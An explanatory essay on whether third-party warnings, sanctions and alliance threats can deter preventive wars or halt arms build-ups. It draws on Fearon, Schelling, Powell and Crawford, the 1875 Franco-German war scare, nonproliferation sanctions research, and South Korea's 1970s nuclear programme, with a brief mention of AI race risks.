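# Whether outside pressure can deter a preventive war or an arms build-up

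## Who presses whom, and what a threat has to outweigh

A preventive war is a war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The attacker usually fears one particular competitor whose army, arsenal or technology is growing, and it expects to do better by fighting now than by fighting or negotiating some years later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, and *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), cites his judgement as a sign of how much such motives matter.

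Outside governments have tried to keep arms build-ups from leading to war by warning the state that was arming or the state that was considering an attack. Examples range from the European war scare of 1875 to the Gulf states' appeals over Iran in 2026. Whether such warnings change anything, and why some do and others fail, is disputed.

The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. It argues that the approach to superintelligence carries a significant risk of war. The race depends on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and most governments have no such models of their own. Middle powers, which have wealth or influence but are not leading the race, can affect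 it only from outside.

### Pressing the rival and pressing the builder

Each of these cases involves three parties. The builder is the state whose arms or technology are growing. The rival is the state that fears this growth and may attack to stop it. The outsider is a third state, a group of states or an international body.

An outsider can try to stop the rival's attack or the builder's arming. Pressure on the rival gives it more to lose by striking but leaves the build-up running, so the reason to strike remains. Pressure on the builder, if it works, reduces that reason. An outsider can also try both, as the United States did in December 1995, when American officials feared that India was about to test a nuclear weapon. They pressed India, the builder, to hold back and, according to a draft State Department (1995) telegram, also urged Pakistan, the rival, not to react if India went ahead.

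Preventive war is easy to confuse with pre-emptive war, which answers an attack that the attacker thinks imminent. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The danger there lies in who moves first, and it may be a matter of hours. In a preventive war the danger lies in the years ahead. July 1914 had something of both, on Fearon's reading: German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power, whereas the advantage of striking first became a concern only quite late in the crisis. (The LessWrong essay writes of "pre-emptive" war, but a war fought to keep another state from reaching superintelligence would be preventive in the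 sense used here.)

An outsider may be able to calm a state that expects an attack tomorrow by showing that no attack is coming. That assurance will not calm a state that is worried about its position in ten years, so the outsider has to tell it something different.

Preventing an action also differs from stopping one already under way. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling reserved "deterrence" for threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and coined "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary act. A driver who parks across a road deters an oncoming driver, who must then decide whether to collide. To make a parked car move, a driver would have to approach it so fast that only the person in the parked car could prevent a crash.

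Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, since otherwise "tomorrow never comes", and a stopping point, because "go back" leaves the distance unclear. It also needs a believable promise about what happens afterwards. Schelling argued that every threat needs such a promise, since "one more step and I shoot" deters nobody who expects to be shot anyway. Under a deterrent threat, the adversary sees the promise kept each day that it stays put and nobody fires. A state that gives in to compellence has to trust that no second demand will follow.

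Telling a rival not to attack is deterrence, while telling a builder to halt a programme that is already running is compellence. The builder will also want reassurance, a promise that nobody will exploit it for stopping. Compellence would do more to remove the motive for war, but on Schelling's account it is also harder to apply.

### From a private word to a military threat

The mildest instrument is the démarche, which the US State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2005) defines as a formal representation of one government's position, views or wishes to an official of another government or of an international organisation. Many démarches are private. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, describes one made to India in December 1995. Ambassador Frank Wisner took a satellite picture of the test site to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary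 and told him that India would only hurt itself by testing.

By 24 January 1996 the Clinton administration had concluded that Rao had decided against testing, according to released cables reported by NDTV, the Indian broadcaster. But State Department (1995) talking points from mid-December show that American officials did not believe he had decided to test in the first place, though they knew he was under great pressure to do so. When a leader was already hesitating, his restraint after a warning is weak evidence that the warning worked. The same problem affects many cases in which the feared event did not happen.

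Public condemnation means objecting in front of an audience, at home or abroad, so that the target must give way or refuse publicly. The Indian episode involved publicity but no public condemnation. On 15 December the *New York Times* reported that the United States suspected India of preparing a test. Some Indian journalists thought the United States had planted the story, and the State Department worried that it would provoke Pakistan.

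Sanctions withhold something the target wants. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and it left. Schelling argues that the threat worked because the French depended absolutely on those supplies, and because cutting them off was not the sort of act that calls for a violent response. Truman had leverage, meaning something the target needs and the outsider can withhold or supply.

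An outside power that makes a military threat adds its own forces to the military balance. During the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles signaled that a Communist attack on the island might bring an American response if it looked like the prelude to an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). They deliberately left this condition vague. In pivotal deterrence, a special case of the military threat, a third power restrains two opponents at once because its choice of side could decide a war between them.

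### What a strike is worth to the rival

The standard account of how large a threat must be starts from the fact that war harms both sides. There should therefore be some division of the disputed territory, money or influence that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why states fail to agree on one. For preventive war, his answer was a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. The builder would like to promise restraint and the rival would like to accept, but Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both know the promise will be worthless once the builder is dominant.

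The rival, in Fearon's phrase, "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the balance has shifted, even if it does not expect the builder to attack it one day. Russia before 1914 might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it, so the promise was not worth proposing.

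Suppose, for illustration, that the two states divide something worth 1 a year forever, and that a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain this year. The whole stream is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The rival expects a lasting share of 0.8 if it strikes now and 0.4 if it fights after the build-up. In either case, it loses 1 by fighting.

Striking now is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to the rival.

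Waiting is worth less to the rival, even if the builder concedes everything this year while it is still weak. That concession gives the rival 1. From next year the builder is strong and will concede no more than the rival could get by fighting then, which is 4 − 1 = 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

The gap is 3.3, so an outsider who relies on threats alone must attach an extra penalty of at least 3.3 to a strike by the rival this year. That is a third of everything at stake for all time, and over three times the cost of the war itself. If the rival thinks there is only a one-half chance that the outsider will act, the threatened penalty must double to 6.6, nearly as much as the strike is worth.

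If the outsider also presses the builder and gets the build-up cut in half, the rival's later share is 0.6. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (6 − 1) = 5.5, so a threat of 1.5 is enough to make the rival hold off. Halving the build-up more than halves the threat the outsider needs. Without any threat, the rival would hold off only if the build-up left it a share of about 0.77, which allows hardly any build-up.

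Fearon's general condition has the same content. Write p₁ for the builder's chance of winning a war now, p₂ for its chance after the build-up, δ for the weight of next year relative to this one, and c for the rival's cost of war. The rival attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34 and the right side is 0.01. The right side is small because the cost of war weakens the rival in both periods, making a strike now less attractive but also letting the builder demand more later. For the same reason, a threat against the rival that applied this year and every future year would narrow the gap far less than one that applied only this year.

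Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this logic applies well beyond Fearon's example. In his account, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the builder makes the demands and leaves the rival only what it could get by fighting, whereas in Powell's the rival makes the offers and need only give the builder what the builder could get by fighting. If war costs the builder 1 too, the builder could secure 6 − 1 = 5 after the full build-up, and the rival would keep the other 5. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the rival.

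| Who sets the terms after the build-up | Rival's later share in a war | Strike now | Wait, at most | Threat needed if certain | Threat needed if half believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (Fearon) | 0.4 | 7 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Builder (Fearon) | 0.6 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Rival (Powell) | 0.4 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Rival (Powell) | 0.6 | 7 | 7.3 | none | none |

The figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real crisis. Changing who sets the terms lowers the required threat from 3.3 to 1.5, and an outsider will rarely know which version is closer to the truth. But in both versions, the threat needed is smaller when the build-up is smaller.

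### What the model takes for granted

A "share" in the model is a chance of winning everything for good. Both states care only about average outcomes, so they value a four-in-five chance of the whole as much as four fifths of it. The build-up takes one year and then stops. Each state acts as a single decision-maker and knows the other's strength and aims. Fearon did not think that real wars fit this picture neatly. He wrote that in 1914 the preventive logic, in combination with other causes, probably made Berlin readier to risk war, and that it did not produce the war by itself. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) likewise treats the preventive motive as varying in strength, depending on how fast a state expects to decline and how inferior it expects to become, among other things.

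The model also leaves out the cost of continued arming. A rival that waits may have to arm year after year to protect itself, which would make waiting worth less than 3.7. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower told Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

A more serious objection is that the basic model takes the build-up as given. Nuno Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs arguing that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. A government has a reason not to invest if it knows its rival can see the investment and would attack over it. War then requires uncertainty about what the builder is doing. If Monteiro and Debs are right, an outsider who reliably holds the rival back also weakens the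 builder's reason for restraint, and so may reduce the risk of a strike but increase arming.

Rising states sometimes attack too, so an outsider who watches only the declining state may be watching the wrong one. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that a rising state would never start a war in Fearon's and Powell's models, because it gains by waiting, yet Germany and Japan, which they class as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War.

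### Four views of outside pressure

Writers disagree about whether outsiders can ever make a large enough threat, and about whether size is what matters. Some think a timely warning is enough, because a government that learns early that others will oppose it can still draw back. Others hold that a state gives way only to an outsider that can withhold something it needs. More pessimistic writers argue that pressure does not remove the motive for war, since the builder keeps growing and its rival keeps fearing the result. Still others hope that public opinion can restrain governments from arming where other governments cannot.

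## The view that a timely warning is enough

On the most hopeful view of outside pressure, a government weighing war mainly wants to know who will fight and who will stand aside. If a power strong enough to change the outcome warns early and clearly enough that it would oppose the war, the government drops the plan, and the outside power does not have to send troops or cut off supplies. Critics of Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in July 1914, reason this way when they blame him for not committing Britain more firmly to France while there was still time.

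In the earlier example, the rival valued a strike at 7 and waiting at 3.7, assuming nobody else would join the war. A warning lowers the value of a strike. Suppose an outsider's entry would cut the rival's lasting share from 0.8 to 0.4. A strike that brings the outsider in is then worth 4 − 1 = 3, less than waiting. If q is the chance that the outsider will fight, the rival holds back when 7 − 4q is below 3.7, so q has to exceed about 83 per cent. If a stronger outsider's entry would leave the rival a share of only 0.1, a chance of about 47 per cent is enough. A warning alone can therefore work if the outsider could change the result of the war and the rival believes it might.

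### Restraining two sides at once

An outsider often has to restrain two governments. The political scientist Timothy Crawford developed the theory of pivotal deterrence for this situation. Knopf (2006), in a review of Crawford's *Pivotal Deterrence*, explains that the theory involves two hostile states and a third power, the pivot, that is strong enough to affect the outcome of a war between them. The two states must fear each other more than they fear the pivot, since otherwise neither would want its help. A second review, *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), adds that the pivot must prefer the status quo and believe that either state would go to war if assured of the pivot's support.

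If A will attack only with the pivot's active help, the pivot can deter A by threatening to stay neutral. If A would attack as long as the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot has to threaten to join B. The pivot must make one of these two threats to each state, and what it tells A must not undermine what it tells B.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A and B each hold half of something worth 10, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 2. An attacker has a 75 per cent chance of winning everything if the pivot stays out, 40 per cent if the pivot helps the defender and 95 per cent if it helps the attacker. An attack is therefore worth 5.5, 2 or 7.5 respectively, compared with 5 for staying at peace. If both are sure that the pivot will stay out, both want to attack. If the pivot promises to fight beside B whoever attacks, A no longer wants to attack, but the value of attacking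 rises to 7.5 for B.

Crawford's solution is for the pivot to keep both states uncertain about what it will do. In the example, a state holds back once it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that the pivot will fight for the other side and no chance that the pivot will help it attack. This advice contradicts the usual view that clear commitments deter best. Knopf thinks Crawford has shown that the question is open but has not settled when ambiguity is better.

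A clear promise to oppose whichever state attacks first would deter both A and B in the example, but only to the extent that everyone can agree on who started the war. Knopf notes that Crawford's cases sometimes turned into a "blame game", in which each side tried to manoeuvre the other into escalating so that the pivot would blame its opponent. In Kosovo in 1998, the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian insurgent force, set out to provoke Serbian repression and succeeded, according to Brookings' *Pivotal Deterrence and the Kosovo War*. The paper argues that Serbian atrocities did not mean that only Serbia needed deterring, and that any explanation of why NATO's policy failed has to include why it did not restrain the insurgents.

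Crawford counts two of his four detailed cases as successes. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, kept Austria and Russia from fighting in the 1870s, and the United States did the same for Greece and Turkey during the Cyprus crises of the 1960s. Crawford counts Grey's policy in 1914 as a failure. He thinks Grey was trying to restrain both France and Germany, though critics consider Grey indecisive. In Crawford's view, the attempt had some effect on both countries in the last days of the crisis, but not enough.

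In this theory, a pivot can restrain two opponents only as long as neither has another useful ally to turn to. Knopf's main complaint is that if everything depends on the distribution of power and the supply of allies, the theory offers no guidance to a foreign minister who has a week to prevent a war and can do little about either. Moeed Yusuf has since built on Crawford's work in a theory of how third parties manage crises between regional nuclear rivals, and South Asian Voices' *Maintaining Nuclear Peace through Third Parties* applies that theory to South Asia.

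### Why anyone would believe a private word

A power that does not intend to fight still wants its rival to think it will, so the rival has reason to discount its warnings. Much of the research on crises has therefore looked at costly signals. Maddux, Sartori and Trager (2019), in *Roundtable XI-16*, give the example of moving troops to an adversary's border, and contrast it with a private talk between two foreign ministers. The political scientist Robert Trager has argued in several works that such private talks can also convey information.

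Trager's first argument, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), is that a listener can learn something from a hostile statement even when the speaker has done nothing but talk. In many models of a crisis, a threatened state either backs down or does not. Trager also lets it look for new allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first. A hostile statement may provoke any of these responses, and a government that is only bluffing has little reason to run that risk.

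A second argument concerns outsiders directly. In *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, Trager shows that an opponent can believe a third party's statements in support of a "protégé", the state it backs, because such support emboldens the protégé. A bolder protégé is more likely to take risks that could drag its patron into a war, so a patron that would not fight has good reason to avoid encouraging it.

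This is a problem for pivotal deterrence, because Crawford's pivot must avoid emboldening either side, while Trager's patron is believed because it emboldens one. When an outsider declares support for the state building up its arms, its warning to the rival becomes more convincing, but the same statement may make the builder less careful.

The size of the demand also matters. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that larger demands can convey greater resolve, so long as both sides stand to gain from avoiding a conflict. By that reasoning, an outsider that asks only for calm reveals little about how far it would go. Anne Sartori, whom Trager cites in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, argues that a state keeps its threats honest to protect its reputation, because it will need others to believe it in later bargaining.

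Under all of these mechanisms, a warning takes no resources to deliver but may harm the speaker afterwards, by damaging a relationship or encouraging a friend to be reckless. On Trager's account, this risk is a large part of why the listener believes the warning.

### The spring of 1875

The war scare of 1875 is the leading example of a warning that seemed to work. France was building up its arms, Germany was its rival, and Britain and Russia were the outside powers. Germany had defeated France in 1871, annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, and imposed an indemnity of five billion francs. In November 1871 Bismarck told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that if a war could not be avoided, a government had a duty to fight it when the losses and risk would be smallest. The historian James Stone quotes the speech at length in *The Political Context*, a chapter of his book on the scare, and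 notes that people still remembered it in 1875.

On 12 March 1875 the French National Assembly passed an army law that gave each of the country's 144 regiments of line infantry a fourth battalion. Germany had already banned the export of horses on 4 March. Bismarck told Lord Odo Russell, the British ambassador in Berlin, that he had proof of secret French orders to buy ten thousand horses. *German Empire (Berlin)*, a published selection of British dispatches, contains Russell's report of the conversation. Bismarck's stated aim was to obstruct the reorganisation of the French army and so delay for as long as possible the war of revenge he said France was preparing.

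The French foreign minister, the Duc Decazes, was meanwhile seeking support from other powers. Between 6 and 11 March he wrote to his representatives in London, Vienna and St Petersburg about the danger to peace, citing the horse ban and a threatening German note to Belgium about its Catholic clergy. Russell, however, wrote on 28 March that Bismarck had nothing to gain from a second war, that German public opinion would not support one, and that France was safe if it did not seriously prepare for revenge or form anti-German alliances.

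On 5 April the *Kölnische Zeitung* published an article inspired by the German government that treated the French reforms as preparation for war. Three days later the Berlin *Post*, which also had close ties to the government, asked in a headline whether war was in sight. Bismarck controlled such papers closely. The head of the Foreign Office's press section told a friend that Bismarck had once dictated a series of articles to him word for word, and Stone thinks the scare articles probably came about in much the same way.

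Russell still expected nothing to come of it. He wrote on 10 April that the articles were meant to remind Germans that their new empire was in danger, and to rally them against France and the Catholic Church. He thought that in two or three weeks Bismarck would leave for his country estate and the agitation would be over.

The remarks Russell heard on 2 May were harder to dismiss. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, called on him, and when their talk turned to art, Moltke said it would suffer much from the coming war. Russell replied that he saw no cause for one. Moltke said that he hated war but that France would force it on Germany by its armaments. To a soldier, he said, France's fourth battalions and the size and expense of its peacetime army implied an intention to attack. He added that the power responsible for breaking the peace was the one that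 made others need to defend themselves, even if one of them marched first. Russell remarked that this sounded like "going to War to prevent it".

Moltke's rule would make any promise to oppose the aggressor useless, because it counted France as the aggressor even in a war that Germany began. Moltke wanted outsiders to put pressure on France, which was building up its arms. He told Russell that the great powers could postpone war or prevent it for good by siding openly with Germany and showing France that revenge was futile, and that Britain had more influence in Paris than anyone.

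Russell gave him a little of what he wanted by saying that if France ever regained the strength to attack, it would find no allies for a war it started. This statement and the warning that Britain soon gave Germany together come close to the double message that Crawford recommends, although Russell was speaking to a German.

Britain and Russia then pressed Germany. On 6 May Count Shuvalov, the Russian ambassador to Britain, raised the matter in Berlin on his way back to London. The same day, *The Times* printed an article from Paris that laid out the German reasoning for a preventive war. Shuvalov carried Russell's report of the Moltke conversation to London, and it reached the Foreign Office on 8 May. That day the foreign secretary, Lord Derby, telegraphed instructions to Berlin. On 9 May Russell told Bernhard von Bülow, who ran the German Foreign Office under Bismarck, that Britain was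 concerned, and offered to help settle the crisis. Tsar Alexander II arrived in Berlin on 10 May for a visit of several days, and his chancellor, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, made a similar representation.

Germany told the outside powers that there was nothing to settle and that its relations with Paris had never been more peaceful. On 13 May Gorchakov reported in a circular telegram that the Tsar was leaving Berlin convinced of Germany's peaceful disposition. The German government said nothing officially to its own public until 1 June, when it admitted in its gazette that the French law had caused some anxiety but denied that Germany had contemplated war or had called on France to revoke the law.

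By 5 June Russell was giving the outside powers credit. He wrote that the German "war party" was dismayed to find that it could no longer rely on Russian neutrality or assistance, while the commercial classes, which had lost money in the panic, were grateful. Peace now seemed to him secure for many years, even if only through the "joint moral influences of Russia and England".

### What Bismarck wanted

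Russell's June dispatch reports that people who favoured war had counted on Russia standing aside and then learned that it would not, which is what the timely-warning view predicts. But historians have argued ever since about whether anyone in a position to start a war had planned one.

The case for a planned attack is weak. It rests on Moltke's talk, the press campaign and Bismarck's speech of 1871. The decision for war belonged to the Emperor, who was 78 and, as Stone points out, unlikely to mount his war horse again. The government also needed the Reichstag's approval to wage a major war. Moltke, the army's most important officer, took preventive war seriously, but this does not show that the chancellor had adopted it.

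Bismarck may instead have meant to frighten France into dropping the army law, or at least into slowing its work. His own explanation of the horse ban supports this reading, and he had done something similar before. In the summer of 1872, during a French debate on military recruitment, Germany had used the threat of war to help President Adolphe Thiers, who wanted a small professional army, against opponents who wanted to copy Prussian conscription. However, in 1875 the German gazette denied having asked France for anything. If that is true, France faced a threat with no demand or deadline, and Schelling's account of compellence suggests that such a threat would achieve little.

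A third reading is that the scare was aimed mainly at Britain and Russia. Bismarck's highest priority after 1871 was to keep France without allies, and a scare would show him who would side with whom. Moltke's appeal for open British support fits this reading, as do the two conversations in April in which the German ambassador in London explained his government's fears to Derby. If the scare was a test, the result was bad for Germany. Russell reported, however, that some of Bismarck's admirers were sure that he had set a trap for Russia and Britain and that his triumph would be complete once his secret motives came out.

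Stone used archival research to settle the question and examined the spring of 1875 as part of Bismarck's policy from 1873 to 1877. In *The War Scare of 1875* he rejects the common claim that the crisis was a turning point in German foreign policy and traces it to principles that Bismarck had long followed. The earlier chapter explains that Bismarck thought a French republic would stay divided at home and repel the monarchies of Austria and Russia. He therefore meddled in French politics to keep a king off the throne, regularly using threats of preventive war. Bismarck had to hide this policy because his own Emperor disliked it, and neither the Emperor nor the other powers would have tolerated open interference.

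That need for concealment removes much of the difficulty with the second reading, because a chancellor who had to disguise his interference was unlikely to publish a demand. It also makes the second and third readings compatible, since pressuring France and isolating it were parts of the same policy. Of the available explanations, Stone's best accounts for a newspaper campaign that was loud but so vague about what France was supposed to do.

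If he is right, 1875 is a poor example of a prevented war, because nobody with the power to start one had decided to. The warnings may have cut short a campaign of intimidation and weakened the officers who wanted to fight. Even that is uncertain, because Russell had predicted in April that the agitation would fade by itself within weeks. But Russell was close to the Crown Prince's circle, which was hostile to Bismarck, and he was convinced that Bismarck wanted Austria's German-speaking provinces, so his account of the chancellor's motives calls for some caution.

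### What the warnings left in place, and what they cost

The French army law survived the crisis, although Germany's complaints about the fourth battalions subsided after the May representations. Britain and Russia had restrained Germany but had not pressed France to stop its build-up. Moltke had as much reason to want a war in June as in April, and he had a new worry, because Russia had shown that it might not stand aside.

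This damaged Russia's relations with Bismarck, who held the affair against Gorchakov for the rest of his life. In his memoirs he recalled telling Gorchakov that a friend does not leap on an unsuspecting friend's back to stage a circus act at his expense, and offering to have coins struck in Berlin with an inscription hailing Gorchakov as the protector of France. Bismarck wrote this after his dismissal in 1890 and with an eye to his own reputation, so it is better evidence of his grudge than of the conversation. The telegram of 13 May seems to have caused most of the offence. By announcing that the Tsar was now satisfied of Germany's peaceful intentions, Gorchakov implied to all Europe that there had been reason to doubt them.

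Gorchakov and Bismarck were rivals before the warning. Stone describes Gorchakov as always jealous of Bismarck, and as the leader of those in St Petersburg who valued France as a counterweight to Germany. The quarrel did not immediately change German policy. In late May the semi-official German papers kept insisting that Russia had never doubted Germany and that the two chancellors had acted together to calm the unfounded fears of Britain and France. In October Russell reported that Germany would follow Russia and Austria on the revolt in Herzegovina, then under Turkish rule.

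Britain's warning seems to have done almost no harm to its relations with Germany. On 29 November Bismarck received Russell very cordially, congratulated the British government on buying its shares in the Suez Canal, and said he had already telegraphed his support to other capitals. Britain had no understanding with Germany to damage, whereas Berlin had counted on its understanding with Russia, so a Russian warning carried more weight and gave more offence.

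In the longer term, the scare of 1875 may have hurt Germany in the way Trager's account of protégés predicts. George Kennan, the American diplomat and historian, began his study of the origins of the Franco-Russian alliance with the scare. In his telling, the French came to believe over the following twenty years that their future depended on an alliance with Russia. They got one in the 1890s, and Germany then faced the coalition that Bismarck had long tried to prevent.

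## The view that pressure works only on states that depend on the outsider

In 1875 Germany took Russia's warning harder than Britain's because it had been counting on Russia. Some political scientists hold more generally that a government gives way only to an outsider that supplies something it cannot easily do without, such as military protection, trade, reactor fuel or technology. On this view, a government can ignore a warning from anyone else, even one that is early, clear and sincere.

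Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes, because outsiders have often tried to stop them. In the main cases, the United States put pressure on the state building the weapons. These cases therefore show directly whether an outsider can halt a build-up, but only indirectly whether it can restrain a rival that is about to attack.

### Why imposed sanctions usually fail

The record of sanctions against nuclear programmes looks poor. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Stopping the Bomb*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Miller's book covers 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a state that had already started a weapons programme. The sanctions succeeded in three of them. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002.

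Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, had already argued that a count of this kind leaves out most of what sanctions achieve. A leader considering a nuclear programme also considers the penalty. Leaders whose countries rely heavily on the United States decide not to start once it has made a believable threat. Those who start anyway have little to lose from sanctions, or want the bomb enough to accept them. Because of this selection effect, the United States imposes sanctions mainly on the governments that sanctions are least likely to sway.

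The effect can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose forty governments each value a bomb at 5. American sanctions would do harm equal to 8 to thirty of them and 2 to the other ten, and all forty believe the threat. Only the ten start programmes, and none of them stops when the United States imposes sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions gives no successes in ten attempts, although the threat has prevented thirty programmes. If two of the thirty had started before the threat existed, they would stop once the sanctions arrived, and the success rate would rise to two in twelve, or 17 per cent.

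That is close to Miller's 14 per cent. But the record would look the same if the thirty had never wanted a bomb, so the imposed sanctions alone cannot show whether the threat deterred anyone. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, compares this to judging traffic laws, which requires looking at the drivers who kept to the limit as well as at speeding tickets.

Miller therefore had to study countries that never started a nuclear weapons programme. He combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with his own data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress committed the United States to punishing states that took certain steps towards a weapon, and Miller treats the threat as credible from 1976. Before then, even states that depended heavily on the United States had little reason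 to expect punishment. If he is right, dependence on the United States should restrain states mainly after 1976. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University found, as he expected, that after 1976 the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to pursue nuclear weapons. This held after he accounted for ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also lowered the odds. By his count, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. He adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

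Other things changed in the same decade. The treaty came into force in 1970, and Fuhrmann suspects that its existence may have changed how states behaved, whether or not they joined. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough by itself. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict sensitive sales. Miller replies that export controls should have hindered every state that wanted to build weapons, whereas the states that stopped starting programmes were the ones close to the United States. This is a good answer on the suppliers, but his four examples show only that the treaty was weak in its early years, and he accepts that it may have grown stronger as more countries ratified it.

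Three successes in 22 attempts fits Schelling's claim that compellence is harder than deterrence. The low success rate could instead be a selection effect, because the governments Washington had to compel were the ones it had already failed to deter. On either explanation, an outsider does better to announce the penalty before the build-up begins.

Sanctions can still stop a programme that is already under way if the government underestimated how likely or how severe they would be. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect punishment. Sanctions did more damage than Iraq and Iran expected when many countries joined in. Iraq backed down, and so did Iran, at least for a time.

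### Threatening to abandon an ally

A state that is building arms often needs protection most from the outsider, but threatening to withdraw that protection is awkward. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a security guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from building nuclear weapons, although alliances are usually thought to prevent their spread by making allies feel safe. An ally in a dangerous region can never be sure that its patron will stay, so it wants both the guarantee and the bomb. The patron therefore has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds and promise to keep protecting it if it does not. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the patron's forces.

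Gerzhoy tests the argument on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's evidence convincing that West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons of its own and gave up the idea only under a combination of American coercion and assurances. If reassurance alone could satisfy any ally, it should have satisfied West Germany, because the United States had given it a treaty guarantee, stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, and kept nuclear weapons there that West German soldiers could physically access under a NATO plan.

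The assurances seem to have mattered a good deal. For several years the United States had offered its allies a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force under joint control. When the Johnson administration dropped the plan, West Germany again began to consider building its own weapons. But the plan had also been the main obstacle to agreeing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union. Rewarding a builder for its restraint may alarm the builder's rival.

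A simple calculation shows why the promise matters as much as the threat. Suppose that protection is worth 10 to an ally and a bomb is worth 4. Let *a* be the chance that the patron leaves even if the ally obeys, and *b* the chance that it leaves if the ally builds. Obeying is worth 10(1 − *a*) and building is worth 10(1 − *b*) + 4, so the ally obeys when

10(*b* − *a*) > 4

The threat of abandonment deters the ally only if building the bomb raises the chance of being abandoned by more than 40 percentage points. If the ally puts that chance at 80 per cent when it builds and 20 per cent when it obeys, it gives up the bomb. If the patron then withdraws some troops for reasons of its own, the ally may conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of being abandoned even if it obeys. The chance if it builds is still 80 per cent, but the difference is now only 30 points, so the ally builds. In practice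 the problem would be worse, because a bomb is worth more to a state that expects to have to defend itself.

Miller thinks Gerzhoy leaves two questions unanswered. The first is how much reassurance an ally needs, since neither the theory nor the German case shows how many troops or what kind of consultation would be enough. The second is why an ally that could foresee the coercion would start a nuclear programme at all. Miller suggests that West Germany may not have expected such harsh treatment because the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

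### South Korea and the French plant

South Korea's interest in the bomb grew out of doubts about American protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division of 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and President Park Chung-hee objected strongly. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* also mentions Nixon's dealings with China, which left Park wondering whether Washington would talk to North Korea without his knowledge. The fall of South Vietnam in the spring of 1975 made the American guarantee look even weaker.

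Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, uses declassified documents to trace the American response. Park had started a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, and his government was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In January 1975 American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years. The *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned that the plant could destabilise north-east Asia, because North Korea would press its allies for a similar capability and China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory.

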